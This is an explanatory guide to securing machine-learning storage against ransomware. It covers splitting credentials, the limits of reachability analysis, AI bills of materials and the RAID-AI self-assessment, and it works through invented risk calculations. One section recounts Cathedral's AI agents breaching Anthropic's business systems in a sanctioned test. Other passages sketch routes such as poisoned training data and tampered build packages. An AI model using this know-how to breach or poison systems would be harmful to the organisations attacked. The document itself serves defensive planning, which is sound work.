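The difference depends on how many components hold the key and how many places it opens. If *n* components hold a key that opens *m* places, *n* × *m* paths run through it. Closing one entry point removes *m* paths, and removing the key's access to one place removes *n*. Here *n* is 3 and *m* is 2. If two components held a key that opened five places, closing one entry point would remove five paths, and removing access to one place would remove only two. Replacing the shared key altogether would still remove all ten.

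For a full split, the company would work out what each component does with the storage. The orchestration tool needs to add new enquiries to one folder. The build runner needs a few made-up examples for its tests. The data scientist needs to read the models and data, but can save results in a separate folder. Only the backup system would hold a credential for the backups. An attacker who took over one of the three components could then not use its key to encrypt or delete the models, the training data or the backups.

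Some weaker paths would remain. An attacker with access to the notebook could still copy the models and data, and one with access to the orchestration tool could add poisoned examples to the next training run.

After the split, an attacker on the build runner could still reach the models indirectly, but not the backups. The runner packages the code that the retraining job runs, so a malicious library on the runner could alter that package and take over the job. Before the split, an attacker didn't need this path because the runner already held the training key. As with LiteLLM, reviewing the source code would not reveal the change. The company could close this path by having the retraining job take reviewed code straight from the repository, or by building the package on a separate machine.

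Unlike closing an entry point, splitting the key also helps against entry points that nobody has mapped. If someone later connects a new tool to the company's storage and gives it a limited key, an attacker who takes over the tool gets only what that key opens.

The benefit disappears if the company stores all the new keys together and lets every component read all of them. An attacker who took over any one component could then steal every key.

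It still makes sense to take the orchestration tool off the internet. That may need only a firewall change, while splitting the key could take days and interrupt a few jobs. The count also treats every path as equally likely, but attackers probably find an open server more easily than they poison a package.

### Testing the doubtful arrows

Some arrows depend on settings that staff may misremember. An administrator might believe, for instance, that the backup storage keeps deleted files for 30 days. If it does, paths 2, 4 and 6 are much less dangerous, because the company could recover its backups. To check, staff can put a test file in the backup storage, delete it with the training key, then try to erase the recoverable copy with the same key. If both deletions work, an attacker with that key could do the same to the real backups.

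Staff can test the notebook in a similar way, using a pickle file that only writes a line to a log when loaded, and check whether the line appears. For the orchestration tool, they can try to connect from a network outside the company. Each test needs the owner's permission and files whose loss would do no harm.

A successful test proves that the arrow exists, but a failed test is weaker evidence because it covers only one action from one place. For instance, the storage might reject the training key when it is used from an administrator's laptop but accept it from the build runner, whose address it allows. Staff should therefore run each test from the component where the arrow begins.

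### How far to trust code-level reachability analysis

Staff can't test every known flaw in every library by hand. An ordinary scanner compares each library's version with a list of known flaws, but doesn't check whether the program uses the faulty part. Code-level reachability analysis adds that check, usually with a call graph.

It can remove a great deal of unnecessary work. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, examined 113 scanner alerts by reading the source code of 16 open-source projects. Only nine alerts were real. When they checked whether each program used the faulty functions, the list shrank from 113 alerts to 42, and all nine real ones were still on it. The check had removed 71 of the 104 false alarms, or about two-thirds. (The paper gives 61.9%, slightly less than its own counts imply.)

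The Python part of that study is very small. Its four projects produced 28 alerts, and the four real alerts all came from one project.

The study also can't show how often such a check would hide a real flaw, because Zhou and colleagues did not examine dynamically loaded code, which a program selects while running, or libraries copied into a package. If an attacker could reach a flaw only through such code, the researchers reading the source and the automatic check might both have dismissed it.

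Automating the check depends on good data about flaws. For 12 projects in the Go language, Zhou and colleagues' own tool cut 121 alerts to 31. Go's vulnerability database lists the faulty functions in machine-readable form, but most advisories for other languages do not, so someone has to find the functions by hand.

#### Code that a program chooses while running

*When Static Reachability Says No*, an October 2026 study of two Python command-line programs, reports a far less encouraging result. The researchers built call graphs with Joern, then ran the programs and recorded which functions ran. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the graph showed no route to 123 of 134 functions, but at least 113 of those 123 ran. The project's own test script alone ran 86 of them. In the other program, Sublist3r, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran.

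Much of the error came from a few missing links in the graph. When a user types a command such as "record" or "play", asciinema stores the matching code in a variable and calls it later. Joern did not connect the variable to the code, so the code and everything it called looked unreachable. Adding four links, three of them for this mechanism, made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

The errors affected security warnings too. A separate scanner had flagged six possible weaknesses in the two programs, and the call graph marked five of them as unreachable, though all five were in functions that ran. The researchers tried a rule that changes a doubtful "unreachable" to "unknown". It corrected 62 of the 113 wrong answers in asciinema, but none of the five that involved a security warning.

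The researchers picked these two programs because Joern's graphs of them disagreed with graphs that other researchers had drawn by hand, so the error rates don't describe Python programs in general. In an earlier study they cite, which covered 39 Python projects, the call-graph tool PyCG found only 49% of the calls made when the software ran. Most of the missed calls were to types built into Python, so that figure probably overstates the risk of missing a flaw in a library.

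AI tools are likely to be hard to map, because an orchestration tool loads whichever components a user has put in the diagram, and an agent chooses its tools while it works. These choices resemble the choice of command that Joern failed to follow.

#### Code in another language

Many Python packages contain compiled libraries written in languages such as C. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* found that only about 2% of the 100,000 most popular packages bundle such libraries from other projects. But so many packages depend on those 2% that the bundled libraries affect 28% of the package index.

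Scanners either ignore these libraries or judge them by version number, which can be misleading because operating system vendors often fix a flaw in an old version of a library without moving to a newer one. A package that includes the fixed copy still appears to have the flaw.

For one flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, the researchers found 241 packages that bundled the relevant library, and 179 of them had a version number on the vulnerable list. After the researchers traced where each copy had come from, 102 were still vulnerable. Their call graphs showed a route from the package's own Python code to the faulty function in only six.

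Six is a minimum, since call graphs miss some routes. But the team confirmed the route for each of the 39 packages it reported across ten flaws, each time with a short Python program that reached the faulty function.

The team also compared their method of tracing copies with four other tools on 217 library files. The method made no false reports and found 99.5% of the real flaws, while at most 33% of the flaws reported by any other tool were real. This comparison favors the new method, because the team used that same method to determine the correct answers for 188 of the files. They separately checked its answers for 97 files by reading how developers had built each package, and every answer was correct.

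#### What to do with a negative answer

Some software treats a finding of "unreachable" as final. For example, the system for ranking flaws described in *CAPE* (2026) classes an alert as a false positive if its analysis finds no route to the vulnerable component. *When Static Reachability Says No* calls a negative answer "absence of evidence", which fits the results better.

Staff have good reason to repair a flaw soon if the analysis finds a route to it. If it finds none, they can move the flaw down the list but should not close the alert. The example company should install security updates on the three machines that hold the training key whatever the analysis finds, since it could lose both the models and the backups through one mistake there. The analysis doesn't help with a malicious package, because the package's author can make it run at start-up.

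Ignoring the analysis would also be a mistake, because staff who have to investigate 113 alerts to find nine real ones may stop reading them carefully.

### What inventories leave out

The map can only include components that someone has listed. An inventory of software libraries is often incomplete even for a single program. Zhou and colleagues tested two popular inventory tools on gym, an OpenAI library for training AI by trial and error. The project's requirements file names 15 libraries, but the tools listed only the five with exact version numbers. They listed 32 when given a lock file, which records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency.

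Python projects often lack a lock file, and creating one can take some work. An automated attempt with one popular package manager succeeded for only 19.1% of the Python projects in the study. A lock file also lists only the Python packages, not the compiled libraries inside them.

Models have their own inventories, called AI bills of materials. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, using a free tool from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The tool scores an inventory by how many of its fields have an entry. Every inventory had the required fields, which mostly identify the model, but fields about the model's limits, safety risks and intended use were often weak or empty.

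Those gaps matter less for tracing an attack than for choosing a model. The greater problem for the map is that none of the tool's five categories of information covers who can change the model, which machines load it or what credentials those machines hold. Even a complete inventory would therefore list the components without showing how an attacker could move between them.

A company can do better for models it trains itself. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, a tool that writes a signed inventory during training, with hashes and details of the datasets and training environment. The inventory still doesn't show who can reach the finished file.

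The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) divides the AI supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. It describes AI bills of materials as still "emerging". It also advises organisations to consider who has access to sensitive data, storage and infrastructure, and which vendors can see their data. Organisations can use the answers to draw many of the arrows missing from the map.

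It also recommends asking suppliers about AI features they add to existing products. A routine update could add an assistant to a document system the company bought years ago, creating an entry point that isn't listed in any inventory.

Some components are hard to list because nobody clearly owns them. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the University of Oxford cybersecurity centre GCSCC, calls these "grey zones" and describes 11. They include build tools that fetch updates automatically, AI tools that staff use without approval, add-ons for agents, models that run on a supplier's servers, and outside firms that label data. The example company's build runner is a grey zone, and its notebook might be too if the data scientist set it up alone.

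The survey for that report had 18 respondents from 13 organisations. About 14 of them (78%), many from technology and security companies, had only limited or partial knowledge of their AI supply chain. The survey can't show how common the problem is, but it suggests that even specialists struggle with it.

Plexal and GCSCC recommend AI bills of materials as a defence against poisoned data and models. Once someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned, a bill of materials helps a company find every system that uses it. It does not detect the poisoning, because a poisoned dataset can have an accurate name, version and hash.

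The example company could find some of the missing components by tracing the training key. If its cloud provider logs each use of the key, staff can check which machines have used it in recent months. They should add any that aren't in the inventory to the map. The logs won't reveal machines that hold the key but haven't used it, so staff should also search settings and code for copies of the key.

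### How Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, testers got into Anthropic through sales and personnel software, which would probably not appear in an AI inventory. Cathedral, a security start-up, ran AI agents against the company under a programme that lets outsiders look for flaws. The agents reached its business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026).

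Cathedral's draft report, which The Washington Post reviewed, describes access to meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and said these held basic account records and some business contacts of customers and partners (凤凰网, *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026). Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

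The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral argues that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations, and calls its findings a warning to American companies. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, did not fully follow the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it accessed only the minimum data, in line with good research practice.

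They also describe the effort differently. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days attacking Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to the business tools. Both accounts could be true if Cathedral's 12 hours cover only the successful attempt. The flaws and the software makers are still unnamed (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*), so outsiders can't check much of either account.

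Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, read the report at the newspaper's request. According to 凤凰网, he thought Cathedral had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, although connecting such software safely is difficult for every company.

The incident shows that an attacker can get in quickly without reaching everything. Cathedral got into the business systems, but on the available evidence it did not get from there to the weights. On a map like the example company's, the third-party software would have arrows to salary records, messages and customer contacts. A criminal could steal that data for extortion, but could not use it to encrypt a model.

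A path to the weights may still have existed. Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it ended the access the same day. Cathedral says it held back. A criminal who went unnoticed for weeks could have searched the messages for passwords or used them to impersonate a colleague. To rule out such a path on its own map, a company has to check whether its business systems contain any credential that opens the model storage.

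## Ranking components and deciding what to fix first: RAID-AI and its alternatives

The example company's map contains seven attack paths, and its staff can't close them all in the same week. They could score how well each part of the system is protected and start with the lowest score, or they could start with the software flaws that public ratings list as most dangerous. Either method can lead them to fix the wrong thing first if it leaves out what an attacker could reach afterwards.

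### How RAID-AI works

RAID-AI (Ransomware Assessment and Incident Defense Framework for AI Systems) is a free online self-assessment. It covers ransomware attacks on AI systems, whether or not the attacker uses AI. According to *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* (Poireault, 2026), Behnaz Karimi developed the framework over two years with help from Yuvaraj Govindarajulu. Both help lead OWASP's work on AI bills of materials.

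It grew out of earlier work by the same pair. In a conference talk, Karimi and Govindarajulu (2025) discussed how ransomware attackers could exploit supply chains, models and training pipelines, and how they could benefit from "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving an AI system more freedom to act than it needs. At the time, Karimi worked for the consulting firm Accenture and Govindarajulu for AIShield, a Bosch start-up that sells AI security. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security References* lists their 2026 IEEE paper, *Ransomware Attacks on AI Systems*, with the subtitle "a Cross-Domain Threat and Control Analysis".

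To use RAID-AI, a security team opens a web page and rates how fully each listed control is in place, on a maturity scale from zero to five. The general controls include recovery, staff training and the protection of sensitive data. The AI-specific ones cover data, tools and runtime (the system while it is operating). RAID-AI also grades controls with labels such as "basic", "advanced" and "high".

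The page turns the answers into dashboards and a PDF report that highlights weaknesses and helps the team set priorities. Karimi and Govindarajulu explain in their documentation how they built the framework and how it calculates maturity and security scores. Karimi told Poireault that senior managers can use the dashboard for an overview while engineers discuss the individual controls.

RAID-AI links its controls to two voluntary US frameworks, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0, so a company that already reports against either one can fit the results into its existing plans. Users can also match attacks to MITRE's catalogues, ATT&CK for ordinary systems and ATLAS for AI, and to NIST's work on adversarial attacks.

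NIST has published two guides that apply its Cybersecurity Framework to particular problems. The ransomware guide by Souppaya and colleagues is for any organisation. Staff describe their organisation's current state and a target state, then work to close the gaps. For organisations that can't do everything, the guide has a shorter list of basics, including allowing only authorised programs to run, locking accounts after repeated password guesses, checking periodically that each account has only the access it needs, and testing whether backups can be restored.

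The AI guide, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is less finished. It is a preliminary draft, published for comment in December 2025. It deals with securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the part on securing AI systems applies directly to the example company's problem. RAID-AI covers the overlap between the two guides, which is ransomware aimed at AI.

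There is still little evidence of how often such attacks happen. Karimi said they are "slowly" appearing, citing a 2025 report on ransomware attackers using data poisoning and the unconfirmed claim that hackers stole Novo Nordisk's models. Public incident records can exaggerate the threat. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, describes ENCFORGE as having encrypted model files, but Sysdig never reported that it did.

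A company short of time should therefore not skip RAID-AI's general controls to get to the AI-specific ones. Recovery and access control protect against all ransomware, including the ordinary kind that criminals use every day.

### Nobody checks the scores

RAID-AI does not connect to a company's systems or require its documents, so it is easy to try and avoids giving an outsider a list of the company's weaknesses. However, the results are only as good as the team's answers, and Poireault notes that the tool does not independently verify anything.

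Honest staff can get a score badly wrong. Suppose the example company's administrator gives recovery a four because the backups run every week and last year's test restoration worked. Both are true, but the training key can still delete the backups. The engineer who reused that key on three machines might have given recovery a one. Karimi recommends filling in the assessment in workshops with managers, engineers and AI security specialists, where the administrator and the engineer could at least discuss the score.

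Other self-assessments are designed to limit overconfidence. The *Self-Assessment Tool* from the SANS Institute, an American security training organisation, has 15 questions and five maturity stages. Under its rules, users can rate a capability no higher than stage two unless they have documented evidence for it. Nobody checks that users follow this rule, but it makes it harder for them to award a high score for good intentions alone.

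The example company could borrow this rule for RAID-AI and make it stricter. A written policy doesn't show that a control works, so staff could require a recent test before giving a score above two to any control that protects the models and backups. The recovery score would then depend on whether the training key could permanently delete a test file from the backup storage.

Assessments also differ in what they cover. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model* rates a company's whole AI security programme in 12 categories, with five levels each. A manager could use it to decide where to add staff, but a good programme can still include a badly configured server. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, starts from risk and is written for developers and policy professionals as well as security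 specialists.

### Ratings for individual flaws

Maturity scores describe a company's defences. Most other rankings start from a known software flaw with a CVE number, a standard identifier such as CVE-2025-3248 for a flaw in Langflow. These rankings assess different aspects of the flaw.

| Signal | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | How easy the flaw is to exploit, and how badly it affects the software | Whether anyone is exploiting it, and where the software is running |
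| EPSS | The estimated chance that attackers will exploit the flaw somewhere in the next 30 days | Whether they will attack this company, and what they would gain |
| CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities | Whether CISA has evidence that attackers have exploited the flaw | Exploitation that nobody has reported, and future attacks |
| SSVC | How urgently an organisation should act, given its answers to several questions | Anything its staff don't know about their own system |
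| Number of known flaws | How many flaws people have found and recorded in a product | Flaws nobody has found, and whether an attacker can reach the known ones |
| Maturity score | How fully staff think a control is in place | Whether they are right, and what an attacker could reach if the control failed |

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) helps companies understand what a flaw can do. Companies can adjust the base score for current attacks and for their own systems, but someone has to do this for each flaw on each system, and again when the system changes. For example, a flaw becomes much more serious when the program that contains it moves from a test machine to a server that holds the training key.

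The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw, based on information such as the flaw's age and whether attack code is public. FIRST, the association of security response teams that maintains CVSS, also runs EPSS and publishes new estimates every day. The estimates help a company with hundreds of serious flaws choose which to fix first, since attackers never use most of them.

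An EPSS score of 0.20 means a 20% chance that someone will exploit the flaw against anyone in the next 30 days, not a 20% chance that attackers will use it to enter a particular company. A company that runs the program behind a firewall faces a lower risk, and one that keeps it open to the internet for a whole year may face a higher one.

CISA's catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, while EPSS predicts how likely a flaw is to be exploited. A listing is a strong reason to act, and it stays relevant for a long time. Attackers were still using the Langflow flaw more than a year after CISA listed it. The absence of a listing means much less, because CISA needs evidence of an attack before it can list a flaw. The catalogue also works best for flaws that have a clear remedy, so it is a poor guide to weaknesses that a developer regards as a design choice, such as the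 missing login in Ray.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree developed at Carnegie Mellon University. In the version for organisations that run software, staff answer a few questions in order: whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether an attack can be automated, and how much harm it would do to people and to the organisation's work. Their answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from deferring the repair to making it immediately.

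Suppose the example company's orchestration tool has a flaw like Langflow's. Attackers are exploiting it, anyone on the internet can connect to the tool, and a script can carry out the attack. If the company also judges the harm to be high, the tree leads to an immediate repair. The same flaw on an isolated test machine would be rated much less urgent. Of the ratings for flaws, SSVC is the best suited to deciding what to fix first because it accounts for the company's own situation.

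All four omit the company's most damaging weakness, the shared training key. It has no CVE number, CVSS score or catalogue entry, and no software maker can issue an update for it. A team that worked only from lists of flaws could finish every item and still leave the key in place.

### Why a well-examined library looks worse

Counting known flaws seems a simple way to find risky software. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) studied 854 machine-learning repositories from GitHub and a database of Python security advisories. Known flaws were most prominent in the model-training library TensorFlow, the image library OpenCV, the Notebook software and the mathematics library NumPy.

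These are also among the most widely used programs in the field, which affects how many of their flaws are known. A flaw becomes known only after someone finds it, reports it and gets it recorded. Popular libraries attract more researchers, and their developers are more likely to have a process for publishing flaws. An obscure library may have no recorded flaws because nobody has examined it.

Suppose one library has 100 flaws and researchers have found 60 of them. Another has 200, but researchers have found only 10. The first looks six times as bad. If the developers repaired all the flaws researchers found, a company that keeps both libraries up to date would still have 40 unknown flaws in the first and 190 in the second.

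The kind of flaw also matters. Foundjem and colleagues found that the most frequent were denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows. An attacker who can only crash a program can cause an outage but cannot encrypt files. A buffer overflow, in which a program writes data beyond the space set aside for it, is more worrying because an attacker can sometimes use it to run code.

The study lists the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the text editor Vim among the dependencies behind the most severe flaws. A company could easily have Vim on its training machine, but someone sending questions to a model normally couldn't reach it. Counts of this kind therefore need the same reachability checks as any scanner's alerts.

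The study used a language model to extract threats from more than 300 articles, and some of its labels also need checking. For example, it classes GPT-2, a language model, as a convolutional network, a type used mainly for images.

A count of a library's flaws still helps with planning. If a library has had 30 security updates in a year, the company needs a quick way to install them and may want to keep the library off machines that hold keys with broad access. Foundjem and colleagues also found groups of flaws around certain libraries and model hubs that lacked effective ways to track flaws and distribute fixes. Slow repair is a better reason to avoid a library than a long list of flaws its developers have already fixed.

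### Testing "fix the weakest first"

RAID-AI rates controls, but a company can also use its scale to rate the components on its map. Suppose staff at the example company rate the agent one, the orchestration tool and the research notebook two, and the build runner and the training key three. The obvious plan is to start with the agent.

To test this plan, staff need to estimate how likely an attacker is to reach the models, meaning to gain the power to change or delete them, which an attacker needs in order to encrypt them. The invented figures below give the chance that an attacker takes control of each component within a year, and the chance that the attacker then gets the training key.

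| Component | Maturity | Chance of entry | Chance of then getting the key | Chance of reaching the models this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 | 40% | None | None |
| Orchestration tool | 2 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Research notebook | 2 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Build runner | 3 | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |

An attacker who takes over a machine that holds the key may not find it or may be caught first, so the chance of success is 50% instead of 100%. The agent doesn't hold the key, so controlling the agent does not give an attacker access to the models.

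If the routes are independent, staff can find the overall risk by working out the chance that every route fails and subtracting it from one:

1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.975) = 0.166

The chance that an attacker will reach the company's models within a year is therefore 16.6%. Staff can repeat the calculation for each repair.

| Repair | Calculation | Chance of reaching the models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.975) | 16.6% |
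| Secure the agent completely | 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.975) | 16.6% |
| Cut the chance of entry through the tool from 20% to 2% | 1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.975) | 8.3% |
| Cut the chance of getting the key from 50% to 5% | 1 − (0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975) | 1.7% |

Repairing the weakest component doesn't reduce the risk to the models. Taking the tool off the internet halves that risk, and splitting the training key into separate, limited keys cuts it by about 90%. The remaining 5% chance that an attacker gets the key allows for mistakes, such as a forgotten copy of the old key.

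An average maturity score would hide this. The five scores average 2.2. Raising the agent's score from one to five would lift the average to 3.0 but leave the models as exposed as before, while raising the training key's score from three to five would lift it only to 2.6, even if that repair cut the risk to 1.7%. A manager who chose repairs by their effect on the average would therefore fix the agent first.

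The key's score of three could be correct if staff store it carefully and replace it every few months. But the score only measures how well staff look after the key, and the danger comes from what the key opens and how many machines hold it.

### How much the invented numbers matter

The weakest assumption is probably that splitting the key will work as well as planned. Staff can check how far short it could fall before the decision changes. Splitting the key could work much less well than planned and still be a better repair than securing the tool, as long as it brings an attacker's chance of getting the key below about 24%.

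An attacker on the build runner could still take over the retraining job after the split. If staff did nothing about this, the runner's chance would stay at 50% while the others fell to 5%. The overall risk would be 1 − (0.99 × 0.995 × 0.975), or 4.0%, which is still less than half the risk that would remain after securing the tool.

The routes may not be independent either. A skilled attacker who wants this company's data might try all three, so success by one route could make success by another more likely. The total risk lies between the largest single risk, if the routes always succeed together, and the sum of all three, if no two ever succeed in the same year.

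| Repair | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 17.5% |
| Secure the tool | 5% | 8.5% |
| Split the key | 1% | 1.75% |

The ranges for the two repairs don't overlap, so the order stays the same however the routes are related. Such a calculation is most useful for ranking repairs, which doesn't require an accurate total. Nobody can say whether the true risk is 16.6%, and a company shouldn't quote that figure to its insurer. If small changes in the estimates had reversed the order, that would have been a reason to collect better information before spending money.

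### Adding the cost

Suppose taking the tool off the internet requires one day of staff time and splitting the key requires five. The first fix lowers the risk by 8.3 percentage points for one day of work, while the second lowers it by 14.9 points, or about three points a day.

The company should therefore start with the tool, even though splitting the key reduces the risk more. If the same person does both jobs, starting with the tool leaves the risk at its full level for one day instead of five. Once both repairs are finished, the risk is about 0.8% regardless of the order.

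A team that ranks repairs by benefit per day can keep choosing small jobs and never get to the large one. A company that stopped after the firewall change would still have half its original risk. If it could make only one of the two repairs, it should split the key.

The agent may still deserve early attention because it could leak confidential documents from the search index. In the invented figures, the chance of a takeover is 40%. Even if every takeover led to a leak and the repair prevented them all, securing the agent would do more good than splitting the key only if a leak cost more than about 37% of what losing the models would cost. A leak could easily cost that much for a law firm with clients' secrets in its index.

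A single ranking for the whole company mixes the risk of losing models with the risk of leaking documents, so staff should decide what they most need to protect before they compare scores.

Fixing the weakest component first is a good rule when comparing routes to the same asset. The tool, the notebook and the runner all lead to the models through the same key. Cutting the chance of entry to 2% would lower the overall risk to 8.3% if done for the tool, 13.1% for the notebook or 15.4% for the runner, so it is better to start with a component that scored two than with the one that scored three.

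The rule also works only if the repairs cost about the same and the scores reflect how easily attackers get in. Here the tool and the notebook both scored two, although an attacker is twice as likely to enter through the tool. Staff can break such ties with the other signals. An internet connection and a flaw in CISA's catalogue would both put the tool ahead of the notebook.

### How quickly to make repairs

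A ranking sets the order of repairs but not their deadlines. Souppaya and colleagues advise organisations to install updates "as soon as feasible", which lets them set their own deadline. CISA allowed three weeks to fix the Langflow flaw in May 2025 but three days to fix the Ray flaw in August 2026.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the centre did not consider them novel and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Companies therefore need much the same fixes as before, but have less time to make them.

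Attacks on Sysdig's decoys began within 20 hours of the newer Langflow flaw's disclosure. A company that allowed itself three weeks after disclosure to fix it could have been open to such attacks for about 20 days, compared with about four hours under a one-day limit.

The deadline for fixing a flaw should depend on the attack path. Three weeks is too long for an exposed service, but a one-day limit on every flaw would be unworkable. Staff would rush updates onto machines that no attacker can reach, and they would have no time to notice a malicious release. The limits below would be a reasonable start for the example company, though it would have to adjust them to its staffing.

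| Problem | Immediate step | Full repair |
|---|---|---|
| A leaked key that opens the models, data or backups | Cancel it within an hour | Replace every other key the same machine could read, within a day |
| A flaw under attack, in a service open to the internet | Take the service offline or restrict access the same day | Update before reconnecting it |
| A flaw under attack, on an internal machine that holds a powerful key | Remove the key or limit the machine's connections within a day | Update within three days |
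| A key with more access than it needs | Give one person responsibility for it within two days | Replace it within two weeks |
| Any other flaw | None | Update in the next monthly round |

Leaked keys have the shortest limit because an attacker can use one without further work. The attacker in LiteLLM's October compromise was trying stolen cloud keys within hours. Cancelling the example company's training key would stop the retraining job, but the job runs once a week and can wait.

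Separating the immediate step from the full repair lets staff act before they have a tested update. CISA similarly allowed agencies to stop using Ray instead of updating it. Restricting access doesn't remove an intruder already inside, so if attackers could have used the flaw earlier, staff also need to search the machine and replace its keys.

Repairs cannot stop an attack as fast as JADEPUFFER's once it has begun, however short the deadline, which is another reason to split the training key in advance.

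A same-day limit also requires someone to read security notices at weekends and have the authority to switch off a tool that colleagues are using. A small company may not be able to promise that, but it could let a monitoring program cut off the tool whenever a listed flaw matches the installed version, and accept an occasional unnecessary outage. Taking the tool off the internet permanently takes less ongoing work. Staff working from home could reach it through a VPN, and the tool's next flaw would usually fall under the three-day limit, or the monthly one if attackers were not yet using it. The VPN would then be exposed to the internet, so its flaws would need the same-day response.
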